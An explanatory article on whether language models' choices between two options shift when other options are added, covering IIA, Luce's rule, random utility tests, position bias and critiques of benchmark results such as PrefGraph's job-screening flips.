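# Menu-dependence in language model decisions: does a model's choice between two options change with the other options it is shown?

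## What does it mean for a choice to depend on the menu?

Many companies now hand small decisions to a language model, a system that is trained on text and responds to a written prompt. The prompt describes a case, such as a support ticket or a job application, and lists the permitted actions. The model picks one. Menu-dependence is a change in how the model chooses between two of those actions when only the other actions on the list change. Economists and psychologists have studied this in people since the middle of the twentieth century, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

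PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* gives a short example. PrefGraph is an open-source software library that checks recorded choices for contradictions. In the example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, screens a job applicant using instructions with explicit if-then rules for each action. The applicant has five years of Python experience building data pipelines at a mid-size financial technology firm and led a migration that cut processing delays by 40 percent, but has no background in distributed systems and came out of a coding bootcamp without a computer science degree. The model picks "phone screen" when the list contains "hold" and "phone screen", but picks "hold" when "auto-reject" is added.

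No single ranking of the three actions can produce both answers. The first answer requires phone screen to rank above hold, so hold cannot rank first. A model that followed such a ranking would therefore choose phone screen or auto-reject from the longer list, however good or bad auto-reject is for this applicant.

The menu is the set of options shown to the model for one decision. The case, which PrefGraph calls the "vignette", is the input the model decides on. Here it is the applicant's record, and it stays fixed while the menu varies. A stable ranking is one ordering of all the options for a given case that explains every choice from every menu. A flip is a choice from one menu that contradicts the model's choice between the same two options on another menu.

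Some changed answers are not flips. If the model had picked auto-reject from the longer menu, the outcome for the applicant would have changed considerably, but a stable ranking with auto-reject at the top would explain the choice. The choice would also have given no new information about how the model ranks hold against phone screen.

A stable ranking rules out almost every possible pattern of choices. The job-screening task has five possible actions, which make 26 different menus of two or more. There are about 310 billion ways to pick one option from each of those menus, and only 120 of them follow from a ranking. PrefGraph chose the applicant above from a larger benchmark to illustrate a flip, so the example doesn't show how often flips occur.

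### Changing the options and changing the list

A menu here is an unordered set of options. Swapping "hold, phone screen" for "phone screen, hold" therefore leaves the menu unchanged. So does putting letters in front of the options, or rewriting "hold" as "keep on file" without altering what happens to the applicant. A model may well respond to any of these edits, and a change of choice after a reordering is called an order effect. But such a change does not show whether the presence of auto-reject affects the choice between hold and phone screen.

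The two kinds of change are hard to separate, because an option added to a written list must take a position in it, which can shift the others. If auto-reject was added at the top, hold moved from first place to second and phone screen from second to third. The PrefGraph page does not give the order of the options on either list, so position may have contributed to the flip. To control for position, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, show the two options of interest in both orders, with and without the added one, and average the results, so that a bias towards whichever option comes first cancels out.

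### Two conditions under one name

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is the condition that other options do not affect the comparison between two options. People use the name for two conditions of different strength, one about choices and one about probabilities.

The choice version forbids flips. If c(S) is the option the model chooses from menu S, and T is a smaller menu of options from S that still includes c(S), then c(T) must equal c(S). In other words, removing options the model did not choose must not change its choice. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) traces this form to the economist Kenneth Arrow's work of 1948 and 1959. In the job-screening case, S is the menu of three and c(S) is hold. Hold is also on the menu of two, so the model should have chosen it there, but it chose phone screen.

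If an observer has seen a choice from every possible menu, the choice version holds exactly when a stable ranking exists. With fewer menus, the choice version can hold even when no stable ranking exists. Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and is never shown all three together. No pair of options has appeared on two menus, so there is no flip, but no ranking fits these choices. If the model were shown all three, a flip would have to appear, because whichever option it picked would have already lost to one of the others. Tests of a stable ranking therefore check for cycles as well as flips.

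The odds version concerns a model that does not always give the same answer. Write P(i from S) for the probability that the model chooses option i from menu S. The odds version requires the ratio of two options' probabilities to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. For any options x and y and any set C of further options, as Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, write it,

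$$\frac{P(x \text{ from } \{x,y\} \cup C)}{P(y \text{ from } \{x,y\} \cup C)} = \frac{P(x \text{ from } \{x,y\})}{P(y \text{ from } \{x,y\})}.$$

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce showed in 1959 that this requirement leads to a very simple formula, now known as Luce's rule. Each option i has a positive score $v_i$, and its probability is its share of the total score on the menu:

$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_{j \in S} v_j}.$$

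The sum in the denominator is the same for every option on a given menu, so it cancels when P(i from S) is divided by P(j from S), leaving $v_i / v_j$. The formula requires each option's score $v_i$ to be the same on every menu, so adding or removing other options cannot change this ratio. If the scores could vary with the menu, any set of positive probabilities would fit the formula.

Economists know the same rule as the multinomial logit, as Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*. Machine-learning researchers will recognise it as the softmax function when each score is written as $v_i = e^{u_i}$. The log-odds of two options (the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are then $u_i - u_j$, so any shift in the log-odds from one menu to another directly measures menu-dependence, even if the favourite option stays the same.

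Luce thought of his axiom as the probabilistic counterpart of Arrow's principle, but for a long time nobody had worked out the formal relation between them. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that probabilities satisfy Luce's axiom if and only if the set of options with a nonzero chance of being chosen obeys the choice version and the probabilities within that set stay in proportion when the menu shrinks. The odds version therefore includes the choice version and also requires stable proportions, a requirement a model can fail without its favourite changing.

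### A worked example

Suppose a model chooses A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent when those are the only options, and someone then adds C. The table shows three possible results, and its last column gives the change in the log-odds of A against B from their starting value of ln(60/40), about 0.41.

| A / B / C after the addition | Ratio of A to B (was 1.50) | Odds version of IIA | Regularity | Shift in log-odds |
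|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 / 32 / 20 | 1.50 | holds | holds | 0 |
| 45 / 35 / 20 | 1.29 | fails | holds | −0.15 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 0.60 | fails | fails | −0.92 |

Regularity is a weaker condition than the odds version. It requires only that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. The new option may lower the probabilities of the existing options in any proportion.

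In the 48/32/20 result, C is chosen 20 percent of the time, and the remaining 80 percent is split between A and B in the same 60 to 40 ratio as before. Under Luce's rule, scores of 3, 2 and 1.25 for A, B and C reproduce the shares in both menus. We can infer that adding C did not change the relative preference between A and B, but not that the same would be true of every other option.

C takes 15 points from A and only 5 from B, so no such scores fit the result 45/35/20, and Luce's rule fails. But the model could produce this result without C changing how it compares A with B. Suppose that before each answer the model draws a complete ranking from an urn whose contents never change, and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. A comes first in 45 percent of the rankings and B in 35 percent. Another 15 percent run C, A, B, and the last 5 percent run C, B, A. Without C on the menu, A wins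 45 plus 15 percent of draws and B wins 35 plus 5, which is the original 60/40. With C on the menu, the result is 45/35/20. C takes more from A because most of the rankings with C first have A second, as one would expect if C resembles A.

The urn is a random utility model, which treats choice frequencies as the result of draws from one fixed probability distribution over rankings. Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, in *discrete choice and applications*, describe the same model with numbers in place of rankings. Each draw assigns a utility to every option in the universe, and the chooser takes the option on the menu with the highest utility. The three also note that every random utility model satisfies regularity. This is because a ranking that puts B first among A, B and C also puts B above A, so every draw in which B wins the larger menu is also one in which B wins the menu of just A and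 B.

The 30/50/20 result is different because B's share rises from 40 percent to 50. An urn with fixed contents cannot produce that increase. B wins on the long menu only when the ranking drawn puts it above both A and C, and only 40 percent of the rankings put it above A. Either C changed how the model compares A and B, or something else changed between the two menus, such as the order of the list.

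The 30/50/20 result shows both a failure of regularity and a change of favourite, but these are separate matters. In a 35/40/25 result, the favourite has also changed from A to B, but B's share has not risen, and an urn in which every ranking headed by C puts A second explains the figures. Someone who recorded only the most frequent answer on each menu would see the favourite change in both results and could not tell them apart. The job-screening record has a similar limit because it contains only one answer per menu. Those answers rule out a stable ranking behind both, but they do not show whether regularity failed.

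All of this concerns true probabilities, but in a sample of twenty answers per menu, the difference between 48 and 45 percent is less than one answer.

### One score or many rankings

A single-utility model is a narrower kind of random utility model, in which each option has one fixed score and choices vary only because of independent noise. PrefGraph's *Stochastic Choice* writes this as $U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $V_i$ is the score and $\varepsilon_i$ the noise, and the option with the highest total is chosen. If the noise has the same distribution for every option, the higher-scoring of any two options is more likely to be chosen on every menu that contains both. The 35/40/25 result therefore rules out a single-utility model of this kind, but not random utility models in general. Luce's rule is the special case in which the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve.

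Single-utility models also rule out cycles. He and Natenzon (2023) observe that the classic models of this family, Luce's among them, impose strong transitivity: if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. Random utility models carry no such guarantee, and three rankings suffice to show it. Put these in the urn with equal weight:

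- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A ranks above B in two of the three rankings, B above C in two, and C above A in two, so by majority A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When all three options are on the menu, each is chosen a third of the time. Regularity holds, and every draw comes from a consistent ranking. Social choice theory calls this the "Latin square", and there the three rankings usually stand for three voters. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that someone who saw the choice frequencies from every menu could recover the rankings and their weights.

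When a model's answers vary, the usual shortcut is to ask several times and keep the majority answer. With this urn, the majority answers form a cycle even though each draw is consistent, so reading the cycle as menu-dependence would be a mistake.

Asking only once has the opposite problem. PrefGraph's *LLM Prompt Consistency* gives the example of a model with a steady 80/20 preference between two Python libraries. If each answer is a random draw, two answers to the identical menu will disagree 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). An apparent flip between two different menus could also happen by chance, even if the added option had no influence. For a model that varies its answers, menu-dependence therefore has to mean a change in the probabilities.

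### When software acts on the answer

A person who compared the two job-screening menus would notice the problem, but an applicant-tracking system normally handles only one menu and records "hold". Where a model returns probabilities, Rajput and colleagues note, production systems apply thresholds to them, log them, compare them between calls and pass them to other routing software, all on the assumption that each probability depends only on the text and the option. Even Luce's rule does not guarantee that. At 48/32/20, the ratio of A to B is the same as on the menu of two, as the rule requires, but a system set to act whenever A reaches 50 percent would act only on the menu of two. If the ratio changes as well, adding "auto-reject" to deal with hopeless applications may also change the outcome for an applicant whom nobody would have rejected. Some such changes are defensible, because a menu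 can carry information about the decision, but the software cannot tell which ones are from the single answer it receives.

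## How can a stable ranking be tested?

The basic experiment varies only the menu. The tester picks one case and one set of instructions, shows the model several menus drawn from the same pool of options, and records every choice. PrefGraph's benchmark uses this design, with five actions per task. For each case, the model sees all ten pairs of actions and five of the ten possible triples, 15 menus in all. PrefGraph scores each combination of case and instructions separately, since a model told to prefer escalation may reasonably rank the actions differently from one told to prefer automation.

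Each menu needs a fresh conversation, because otherwise the model can see its earlier answers and stay consistent with them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on menus of investment portfolios and sent every query in a separate session. The tester also has to decide what to do with answers that name nothing on the menu. In PrefGraph's test of GPT-4o-mini on choices between Python packages, 7 of the 60 answers under one prompt were unusable, and the analysis left them out. Leaving out such answers is harmless if they are spread evenly across the menus, but it hides an effect of the menu if the model refuses mainly when one particular option is present.

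### Looking for cycles

The strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP) requires that the preferences shown by all the choices contain no cycle. To check it, the tester draws a dot for each option. For every choice, the tester then draws an arrow from the chosen option to each option the model rejected on that menu (PrefGraph, *Abstract Choice Theory and Menu-Based Analysis*). An arrow from X to Y means that X must rank above Y in any ranking that explains the choices. If a path of arrows leads from an option back to itself, that option would have to rank above itself, so no ranking can explain the choices.

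The table applies this to the job applicant from the opening example. PrefGraph recorded the first and last answers, and the middle two are hypothetical.

| Menu | Choice | New arrows |
|---|---|---|
| hold, phone screen | phone screen | phone screen → hold |
| auto-reject, hold | hold | hold → auto-reject |
| auto-reject, phone screen | phone screen | phone screen → auto-reject |
| auto-reject, hold, phone screen | hold | hold → phone screen |

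Ranking phone screen first, hold second and auto-reject third fits the choices from the first three menus. The fourth choice adds an arrow from hold to phone screen, which forms a cycle with the first arrow. A flip always produces a two-arrow cycle like this one, but cycles can also be longer. If the model had picked auto-reject on the third menu, the arrows would have run from phone screen to hold to auto-reject and back to phone screen.

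If there is no cycle, a ranking exists and is easy to find. At least one option has no arrow pointing at it. We put that option first, delete it along with its arrows, and repeat with the rest. The resulting list places every chosen option above the ones the model rejected for it. If two options have no incoming arrows at any step, the choices fit more than one ranking. This cannot happen when the data cover all ten pairs, because every two options then have an arrow between them.

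One cycle is enough to fail the test, however many of the other choices agree. The Houtman-Maks index, which takes its name from the authors of a 1985 paper, measures how far the choices are from passing. It is the share of choices in the largest subset that contains no cycle. For T choices,

$$HM = 1 - \frac{\text{smallest number of choices whose removal leaves no cycle}}{T}.$$

In the table, removing the fourth choice leaves three consistent choices out of four, so the index is 0.75. In the Python package test, the index was 0.95 under instructions to be careful and put stability first, with 57 of 60 choices consistent.

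The index cannot fall below 0.47 on PrefGraph's 15 menus, so a score near 0.5 is close to the worst possible. Whatever the answers are, a ranking drawn at random agrees with each answer from a pair half the time and with each answer from a triple a third of the time, which makes 6.67 agreements on average. Some ranking must do at least as well as the average, so at least 7 of the 15 choices are always consistent with a single ranking. The index also does not give an error rate, since a mistaken choice that contradicts no other choice does not lower it. Dembo found that three existing measures of rationality, which researchers often use as stand-ins for error rates, are each unreliable in some way when the choices contain errors.

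### What a pass rules out

Passing the test is weaker evidence of a stable ranking when a model without one could easily pass by luck. A test on three options has four menus, the three pairs and the full set, so there are 2³ × 3 = 24 possible sets of answers, and six of them follow from a ranking. A model that picks at random, with equal chances for every option on the menu, would therefore pass a quarter of the time, which makes a three-option test weak.

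With five options, ten pairs and five triples, there are 2¹⁰ × 3⁵ = 248,832 possible sets of answers. Each of the 120 rankings produces exactly one of them, and no two rankings produce the same one, because any two rankings disagree about at least one pair. The chance of passing at random is

$$\frac{120}{2^{10} \times 3^{5}} \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 0.05 percent. The triples do most of the work here. On the pairs alone, a random chooser would pass 12 percent of the time (120/1,024). If it does, it must still hit the one right option in each of five triples, which has a chance of 1 in 243.

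A pass is therefore strong evidence against random picking, but it doesn't show that the choices are good. As PrefGraph points out, a model that always picks the same wrong answer gets a perfect score. A model that always takes the harshest available action without reading the CV would also get a perfect score.

The test can also miss a real menu effect. If only one of the ten possible triples causes a flip, there is a 50 percent chance that it is not among the five shown. A model with a stable ranking can also fail the test because of occasional errors. If it chooses against its ranking on one menu in twenty, it has only a 46 percent chance of completing 15 menus without an error, and most single errors create a cycle.

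A model that always picks the first option on the list can appear to have a stable ranking without comparing the options. If the tester always lists the available actions from mildest to harshest, the model picks the mildest one every time, and its choices fit a stable ranking perfectly. If the tester shuffles each list instead, the same model's choices look random and almost always fail the test.

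### Balancing the order

Order effects nearly that strong do occur. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, asked three small models to choose the stronger of two CVs. The CVs covered four professions and four quality levels, and both CVs in each pair came from the same level. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model unaffected by order would pick the first CV half the time. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the model picked the first CV, with 192 comparisons for each figure.

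| Quality of both CVs | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 | 63 | 82 |
| Good | 23 | 11 | 83 |
| Mediocre | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Weak | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models favour the first CV when both are excellent and the second when both are weak. Yin and colleagues saw the same reversal when they asked for the best wall colour for a child's room. GPT-4o-mini chose the first colour 98 percent of the time when both colours came from the most suitable group, and 21 percent when both came from the least suitable. For Claude 4 Sonnet, a larger model, the figures were 91 and 2 percent. The experimenters deliberately chose near-equal pairs in which neither option won consistently, so a clearly better candidate might well win from either position.

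The direction of the bias changes with the quality of the options, so a tester cannot measure it once and subtract it in every case. The tester has to balance the order of the options within each case.

Adding a third option to a pair also creates a middle position, which a model may favour. When GPT-4o-mini was shown three CVs in all six orders, it preferred the one in the middle at three of the four quality levels. For one group of colours, it chose the middle option every time. PrefGraph used the same model for job screening. If its longer list ran in the order auto-reject, hold, phone screen, a preference for the middle position would be enough to produce the flip. Showing every menu in every order deals with this problem but takes 50 prompts instead of 15 (two for each pair and six for each triple). A menu of five has 120 orders, so with longer lists testers can usually test only a sample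 of the orders.

Balancing the order of the options can also hide a preference. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, and at temperature 0 the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. If position bias is strong, such a model picks whichever option comes first, and averaging over the two orders gives a tie. Yin and colleagues got this result for all twelve of their colour pairs (four for each model). When they then asked about each pair 600 times at temperature 1, where answers vary more, they found a statistically significant preference in eight of the twelve colour pairs and five of twelve CV pairs.

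They call a preference "robust" if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0, and "fragile" if it appears only in the repeated answers. The fragile preferences were generally small (GPT-4o-mini, for instance, split 56 to 44 between two colours), but they show that a tie at temperature 0 is not good evidence of indifference.

### Testing repeated answers

When a model's answers to the same menu vary, a single ranking is too strict a standard. The test is then whether a random utility model can explain how often each option is chosen, that is, whether one urn of rankings with fixed contents could produce the results on every menu. PrefGraph runs this test on 20 answers per menu, sampled at temperature 0.7.

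Regularity gives a quick first check that needs only the pair frequencies. Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80 percent of the time. Each option then gets only 20 percent in one of its pairings. Under regularity, its share on the menu of three can't be higher than that, so the three shares can add up to at most 60 percent. They have to add up to 100 percent, so no urn can produce these pair frequencies. In the earlier urn with three rankings in a cycle, each option's lowest share in a pairing was a third, so the three shares could still add up to 100 percent.

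With three options, regularity across all the menus is enough for an urn to exist. With four or more it isn't, and a full test is necessary. PrefGraph gives every possible ranking r an unknown weight $w_r$ and looks for weights that are never negative, add up to 1, and satisfy

$$\sum_{r \text{ puts } i \text{ first in } S} w_r = P(i \text{ from } S)$$

for every option i on every menu S. This is a linear programme, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly when it is small. Five options have 120 rankings, but ten have about 3.6 million.

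Sampling error matters a great deal when the added option is one the model never picks. Suppose a model splits evenly between A and B, and still does when the tester adds such an option, C. The tester collects 20 answers from each menu. Unless the count for A is the same both times, either A's or B's observed share has gone up, which breaks regularity. The two counts match only 13 percent of the time, so a test that took the frequencies at face value would fail this stable model 87 percent of the time. In 2018, Kitamura and Stoye published a statistical test of whether the frequencies are further from the nearest random utility model than sampling error would explain.

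A check that takes less compute is to rerun the SARP test at temperature 0. In its package experiment, PrefGraph found cycles under two of five prompts at temperature 0.7. One disappeared at temperature 0, and PrefGraph attributed it to sampling. The other remained, and PrefGraph counted it as a real inconsistency. A cycle that remains at temperature 0 is reasonable evidence against a single ranking, but not against a random utility model, whose most probable answers can form a cycle, as in the urn with three rankings.

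### How many answers are enough?

Testing the odds version of IIA takes a lot of data, even for one pair and one triple. According to Seshadri and Ugander, Luce roughly calculated when he introduced his axiom that such a test would need thousands of samples.

The earlier worked example leads to a similar figure. If a model gives N answers to a menu, the sampling variance of the log-odds of A against B is approximately

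$$\frac{1}{N\,P(A)} + \frac{1}{N\,P(B)},$$

and the variances for the two menus add up. When 60/40 turned into 45/35/20, the log-odds shifted by 0.15. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that at the usual 5 percent significance level, a tester needs about 3,000 answers per menu. The change from 60/40 to 30/50/20 is a shift of 0.92 and needs only about 90. With 20 answers per menu, the standard error of the shift is about 0.7, so 20 repeats can catch a dramatic reversal but will tell us almost nothing about a moderate change in the odds.

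Checking every menu is harder, because a violation could be confined to one option on one menu and the test has to be able to find it there. Seshadri and Ugander prove a lower bound on the number of samples that even the best possible test needs in the worst case. The bound grows with the square root of d, the sum of the sizes of all the menus under test, with an adjustment for how the menus overlap. PrefGraph's 15 menus have a d of 35. For 20 options, the 190 pairs have a d of 380, while all possible menus together have a d of about 10.5 million. The bound therefore grows exponentially with the number of options when every menu is tested, but only linearly when the test is limited to pairs. In both cases, detecting a violation half as large takes four times as many samples.

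These results give growth rates with unknown constants, so they can't show that a particular sample is big enough. They do favour choosing a few important menus in advance over testing IIA in general. So do the simulations that Seshadri and Ugander describe, in which the standard general-purpose econometric tests often rejected IIA for data that satisfied it, even in very large samples, and often failed to reject it for data that did not.

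### Measuring shifts in probability

Some models supply the probabilities directly, which removes the need to estimate them from repeated answers. For models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster read the internal scores that the model gives to the labels "A" and "B" just before it answers. The difference between the two scores is the log-odds. They record it for two portfolios, add a third that has both a lower return and a higher risk than either, and record it again. If D is the change, their index of IIA is

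$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}},$$

which equals 1 when the odds don't move and approaches 0 as the shift grows. The worked example's shifts of 0.15 and 0.92 would score 0.92 and 0.57.

Log-odds also make position bias easier to remove. Suppose being listed first adds 3 points of log-odds, and the model prefers portfolio X to Y by 0.2 apart from position. The portfolio listed first then leads by 3.2 when it is X and by 2.8 when it is Y. Half the difference between these leads is 0.2, the model's preference for X without the position bias. At temperature 0, the same model would choose whichever portfolio came first, so its answers across the two orders would suggest a tie. Buchanan and Foster make this correction for every pair. The correction is exact only if being listed first adds the same amount in both orders.

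After the correction, all twelve models scored at least 0.857 for transitivity (no cycles among three pairs), but their IIA index scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920. A model can evidently rank pairs consistently and still substantially change its odds of choosing one option over another when a useless option appears.

A large shift in log-odds may not matter much. If an option's probability against a single rival falls from 99.9 to 99 percent, the log-odds move by 2.3, but the model still strongly prefers the same option. Rajput and colleagues therefore measure shifts only in cases where both the right answer and its strongest rival get at least 5 percent. They test Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Jev rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.01 and sometimes returns zero, which has no logarithm, so they add 0.005 to each probability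 before taking logarithms.

Jev is also noisy. When Rajput and colleagues sent it the same question twice, the log-odds typically differed by about 0.1. This noise cancels out in an average of signed shifts because it is as often positive as negative. But shifts can go in different directions for different cases, so a signed average may be close to zero even when every case moves. Measuring the size of the shifts requires taking absolute values, and then the noise no longer cancels. The absolute difference between two noisy readings is almost never zero, so averaging thousands of them gives a positive number even if the menu has no effect.

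The remedy is to run every menu twice and subtract an estimate of the noise. Let ΔL be the measured shift between the menu of two and the menu of three, let $n_2$ be the difference between two runs of the menu of two, and let $n_3$ be the same for the menu of three. The squared excess is

$$y = \Delta L^2 - \frac{n_2^2 + n_3^2}{2}.$$

Suppose each reading is the true value plus independent noise, with variance $\sigma_2^2$ on the short menu and $\sigma_3^2$ on the long one. On average, ΔL² is then the squared true shift plus $\sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2$. Two runs of the same menu differ only because of noise, so $n_2^2$ averages $2\sigma_2^2$ and $n_3^2$ averages $2\sigma_3^2$. Half the sum of $n_2^2$ and $n_3^2$ therefore averages $\sigma_2^2 + \sigma_3^2$, which is the noise to be removed from ΔL², even if one menu is noisier than the other.

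With a true shift of 0.2 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 on each menu, ΔL² averages 0.06, and its square root overstates the shift as 0.24. Subtracting the 0.02 due to noise leaves 0.04, whose square root is the correct 0.2. For a single case, y can easily be negative, so the square root must be taken only after averaging y over many cases. On simulated data with no true shift, Rajput and colleagues found that y averaged zero, while subtracting absolute noise from the absolute shift gave a spurious positive effect.

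The same problem affects Buchanan and Foster's index for closed models whose probabilities they had to estimate from repeated answers. The index uses the absolute shift, so sampling error makes those models look more menu-dependent than they are. The scores for models with public weights don't have this problem, because Buchanan and Foster read the probabilities directly.

### Adding a clone

A shift in the odds is sometimes reasonable. The clearest example is when the added option is a clone, which restates an existing option in other words. Suppose a model splits 60/40 between A and B, and then B′, which means the same as B, is added. Luce's rule gives B′ the same score as B, so B′ takes share from both A and B, and A drops from 60 percent to 43 even though B′ offers nothing new. The economist Gérard Debreu raised this objection in 1960. Transport researchers call it the red bus/blue bus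 problem, because painting half the buses another colour should not reduce the share of people who drive.

The psychologist Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects (1972) avoids this result. In it, the chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and drops every option that lacks it, repeating this until one option is left. B and B′ have the same features, so any feature that eliminates one also eliminates the other, and A is still chosen 60 percent of the time.

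| | A / B / B′ (percent) | Shift in log-odds, A against B | Shift in log-odds, A against B and B′ together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's rule | 42.9 / 28.6 / 28.6 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Elimination by aspects | 60 / 20 / 20 | +0.69 | 0 |

The figure 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. Luce's rule satisfies the odds version of IIA and gives the silly answer, while elimination by aspects violates it and gives the sensible one. Both are random utility models, so both would pass a random utility test, but the clone test can distinguish them.

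Before collecting any data, Rajput and colleagues decided which results would support each theory. For Luce's rule, the shift between A and B had to be within 0.10 of zero, and the shift against the two twins together had to be compatible with −0.69. For elimination by aspects, these two criteria were swapped. Any other result would count as intermediate, including the one they later found for Jev. An intermediate result is harder to interpret than one that fits either theory, because real clones are paraphrases. Rajput and colleagues excluded 69 of their 2,500 clones from the main test because a measure of textual similarity put them closer to A than to B. Even with the remaining clones, a model might split the share unevenly because it responds to wording, or because the paraphrase fits the case slightly better or worse than the original.

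## Do language models keep one ranking when the menu changes?

GPT-4o-mini usually keeps one ranking when the menu changes. PrefGraph's benchmark, the source of the job-screening example, gives the model five office tasks with ten cases each. Every case comes with five alternative sets of instructions: a bare instruction, if-then rules, a preference for caution, a preference for automation, and a request for numbered reasoning. Each of the 250 combinations of case and instructions has 15 menus, so the model answered 3,750 questions, all at temperature 0.

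A single ranking explained all 15 answers in 84 percent of the combinations, against about 0.05 percent for a model that picks at random.

| Task | Combinations that fit one ranking (percent) | Flips | Flips per 100 three-option menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert triage | 92 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Customer support | 88 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Purchase approval | 84 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Content moderation | 82 | 9 | 3.6 |
| Job screening | 74 | 15 | 6.0 |
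| All tasks | 84 | 37 | 3.0 |

The counts in PrefGraph don't support its claim that in job screening and content moderation a third option "frequently reverses" the preference between the original two. There were 37 flips across 1,250 three-option menus (five per combination), or about 3 per 100 menus. Even in job screening the rate is 6 per 100. The share of menus affected may be slightly lower, because one menu produces two flips if the model picks an option that lost to each of the others when only two options were shown.

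Job screening can have a 26 percent failure rate with so few flips because one cycle is enough to fail the test. If every slip caused a cycle, slips on 2 percent of menus would produce that rate.

Four combinations failed in alert triage, which had two flips, and six failed in customer support, which had three, so at least five combinations failed without a flip. This probably happened because the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A when shown pairs, but was never shown all three options together, since PrefGraph shows only half of the possible triples.

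The instructions made little difference overall. Averaged over the five tasks, pass rates ranged from 80 percent for the bare instruction to 88 percent for the one favouring automation. PrefGraph concludes that the if-then rules and the cautious instructions generally do better than the bare one, but 42 and 41 of 50 combinations passed under them, compared with 40 under the bare instruction. Under the if-then rules, all ten purchasing combinations passed but only six of the ten job screening combinations did. This gap is bigger, but ten combinations per task is too few to be confident about it.

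PrefGraph also calls it paradoxical that the clear moderation cases are less stable than the ambiguous and adversarial ones (60 percent against 100). The percentages imply only three clear moderation cases, each tested under five instructions, so the 60 percent is 9 passes out of 15. One awkward case could account for most of the failures. Some moderation failures also occur because the model refuses every mild action on the menu, which the test counts as a contradiction.

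### Are the flips noise?

PrefGraph calls the inconsistency "structural, not noise". Its evidence is a second run in which the model answered each menu 20 times at temperature 0.7. The model's choice varied across those repeats on only 8 to 12 percent of the menus.

This does show that the model usually gives the same answer when it sees the same menu again. But 300 of the 3,750 menus (8 percent) drew mixed answers, and the 37 flips can involve at most 74 menus, so every flip could have happened on a menu where the model wavers. To support its claim, PrefGraph would need to show flips between menus on which all 20 answers agree. If the model chose "phone screen" 20 times out of 20 from the short list and "hold" 20 times out of 20 from the longer one, chance could not explain the difference. PrefGraph publishes the raw answers, so anyone could run this check, but its write-up doesn't include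 it.

The flips come from the temperature 0 run, where sampling has almost no influence, so repeating the same prompts would probably reproduce most of them. That doesn't make them structural, because when the model is close to indifferent between two actions, a small change to the prompt, such as a different option order, can reverse its choice every time. PrefGraph does not report balancing the order of the options.

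The repeated answers were also put through a random utility test, and fewer combinations passed. The pass rate was between 54 and 74 percent, depending on the task, although the figures for purchase approval are based on incomplete data. PrefGraph interprets the drop as a sign that repeated sampling reveals inconsistencies that don't show up in single answers.

I would expect the pass rates to rise, if anything, because the random utility test is more lenient. Any model that always follows a single ranking passes it. A model can pass at temperature 0 and still fail the random utility test because its choices really do depend on the menu, for instance if adding C raises B's share from 20 to 40 percent while A remains the favourite. But sampling error could also lower the pass rates, and PrefGraph does not report whether its test allows for it.

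If the test treats the observed frequencies as exact, a single stray answer can cause a failure. A stable model that prefers A to B 95 percent of the time and never picks C would appear to violate regularity 69 percent of the time when C is added to the menu. Stray answers are also common enough to matter, since between 71 and 85 percent of the combinations would contain at least one mixed menu if mixed menus were spread evenly. The random utility pass rates are therefore weak evidence of menu-dependence until someone reruns the test with an allowance for sampling error.

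The benchmark is also limited to one model from 2024, which wrote the cases itself. It has no human comparison, and its results appear in software documentation, not in a reviewed paper. The write-up says that only 150 of the 250 combinations had enough data for analysis. That seems wrong, because the temperature 0 pass rates for every task and set of instructions are multiples of 10 percent, as they would be with ten combinations each. If only 150 did count, the flip rate would be about 5 per 100 three-option menus instead of 3.

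### A steady order with unsteady odds

GPT-4o-mini is also one of the twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested on investment portfolios. Each portfolio has an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures its risk. The model had to answer with a single token, the letter of its choice, and so had no room to reason first. Six indices then score its choices from 0 to 1. Besides transitivity and the IIA index, which records how far a useless third portfolio shifts the odds, there are four:

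- Completeness is the share of the model's probability that goes to the letters on offer.
- Reflexivity is high if the model gives two identical portfolios equal probability.
- Monotonicity requires it to prefer a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk.
- Continuity requires the preference to pass through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse than a fixed alternative to better.

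Every model scored perfectly on monotonicity and continuity. The table shows the results for transitivity and IIA. Its last column expresses the IIA index as the factor by which the odds between two portfolios would change if every comparison shifted by the same amount.

| Model | Transitivity | IIA index | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
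| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 1.4 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 1.6 times |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 2.1 times |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 2.4 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3.0 times |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 3.0 times |
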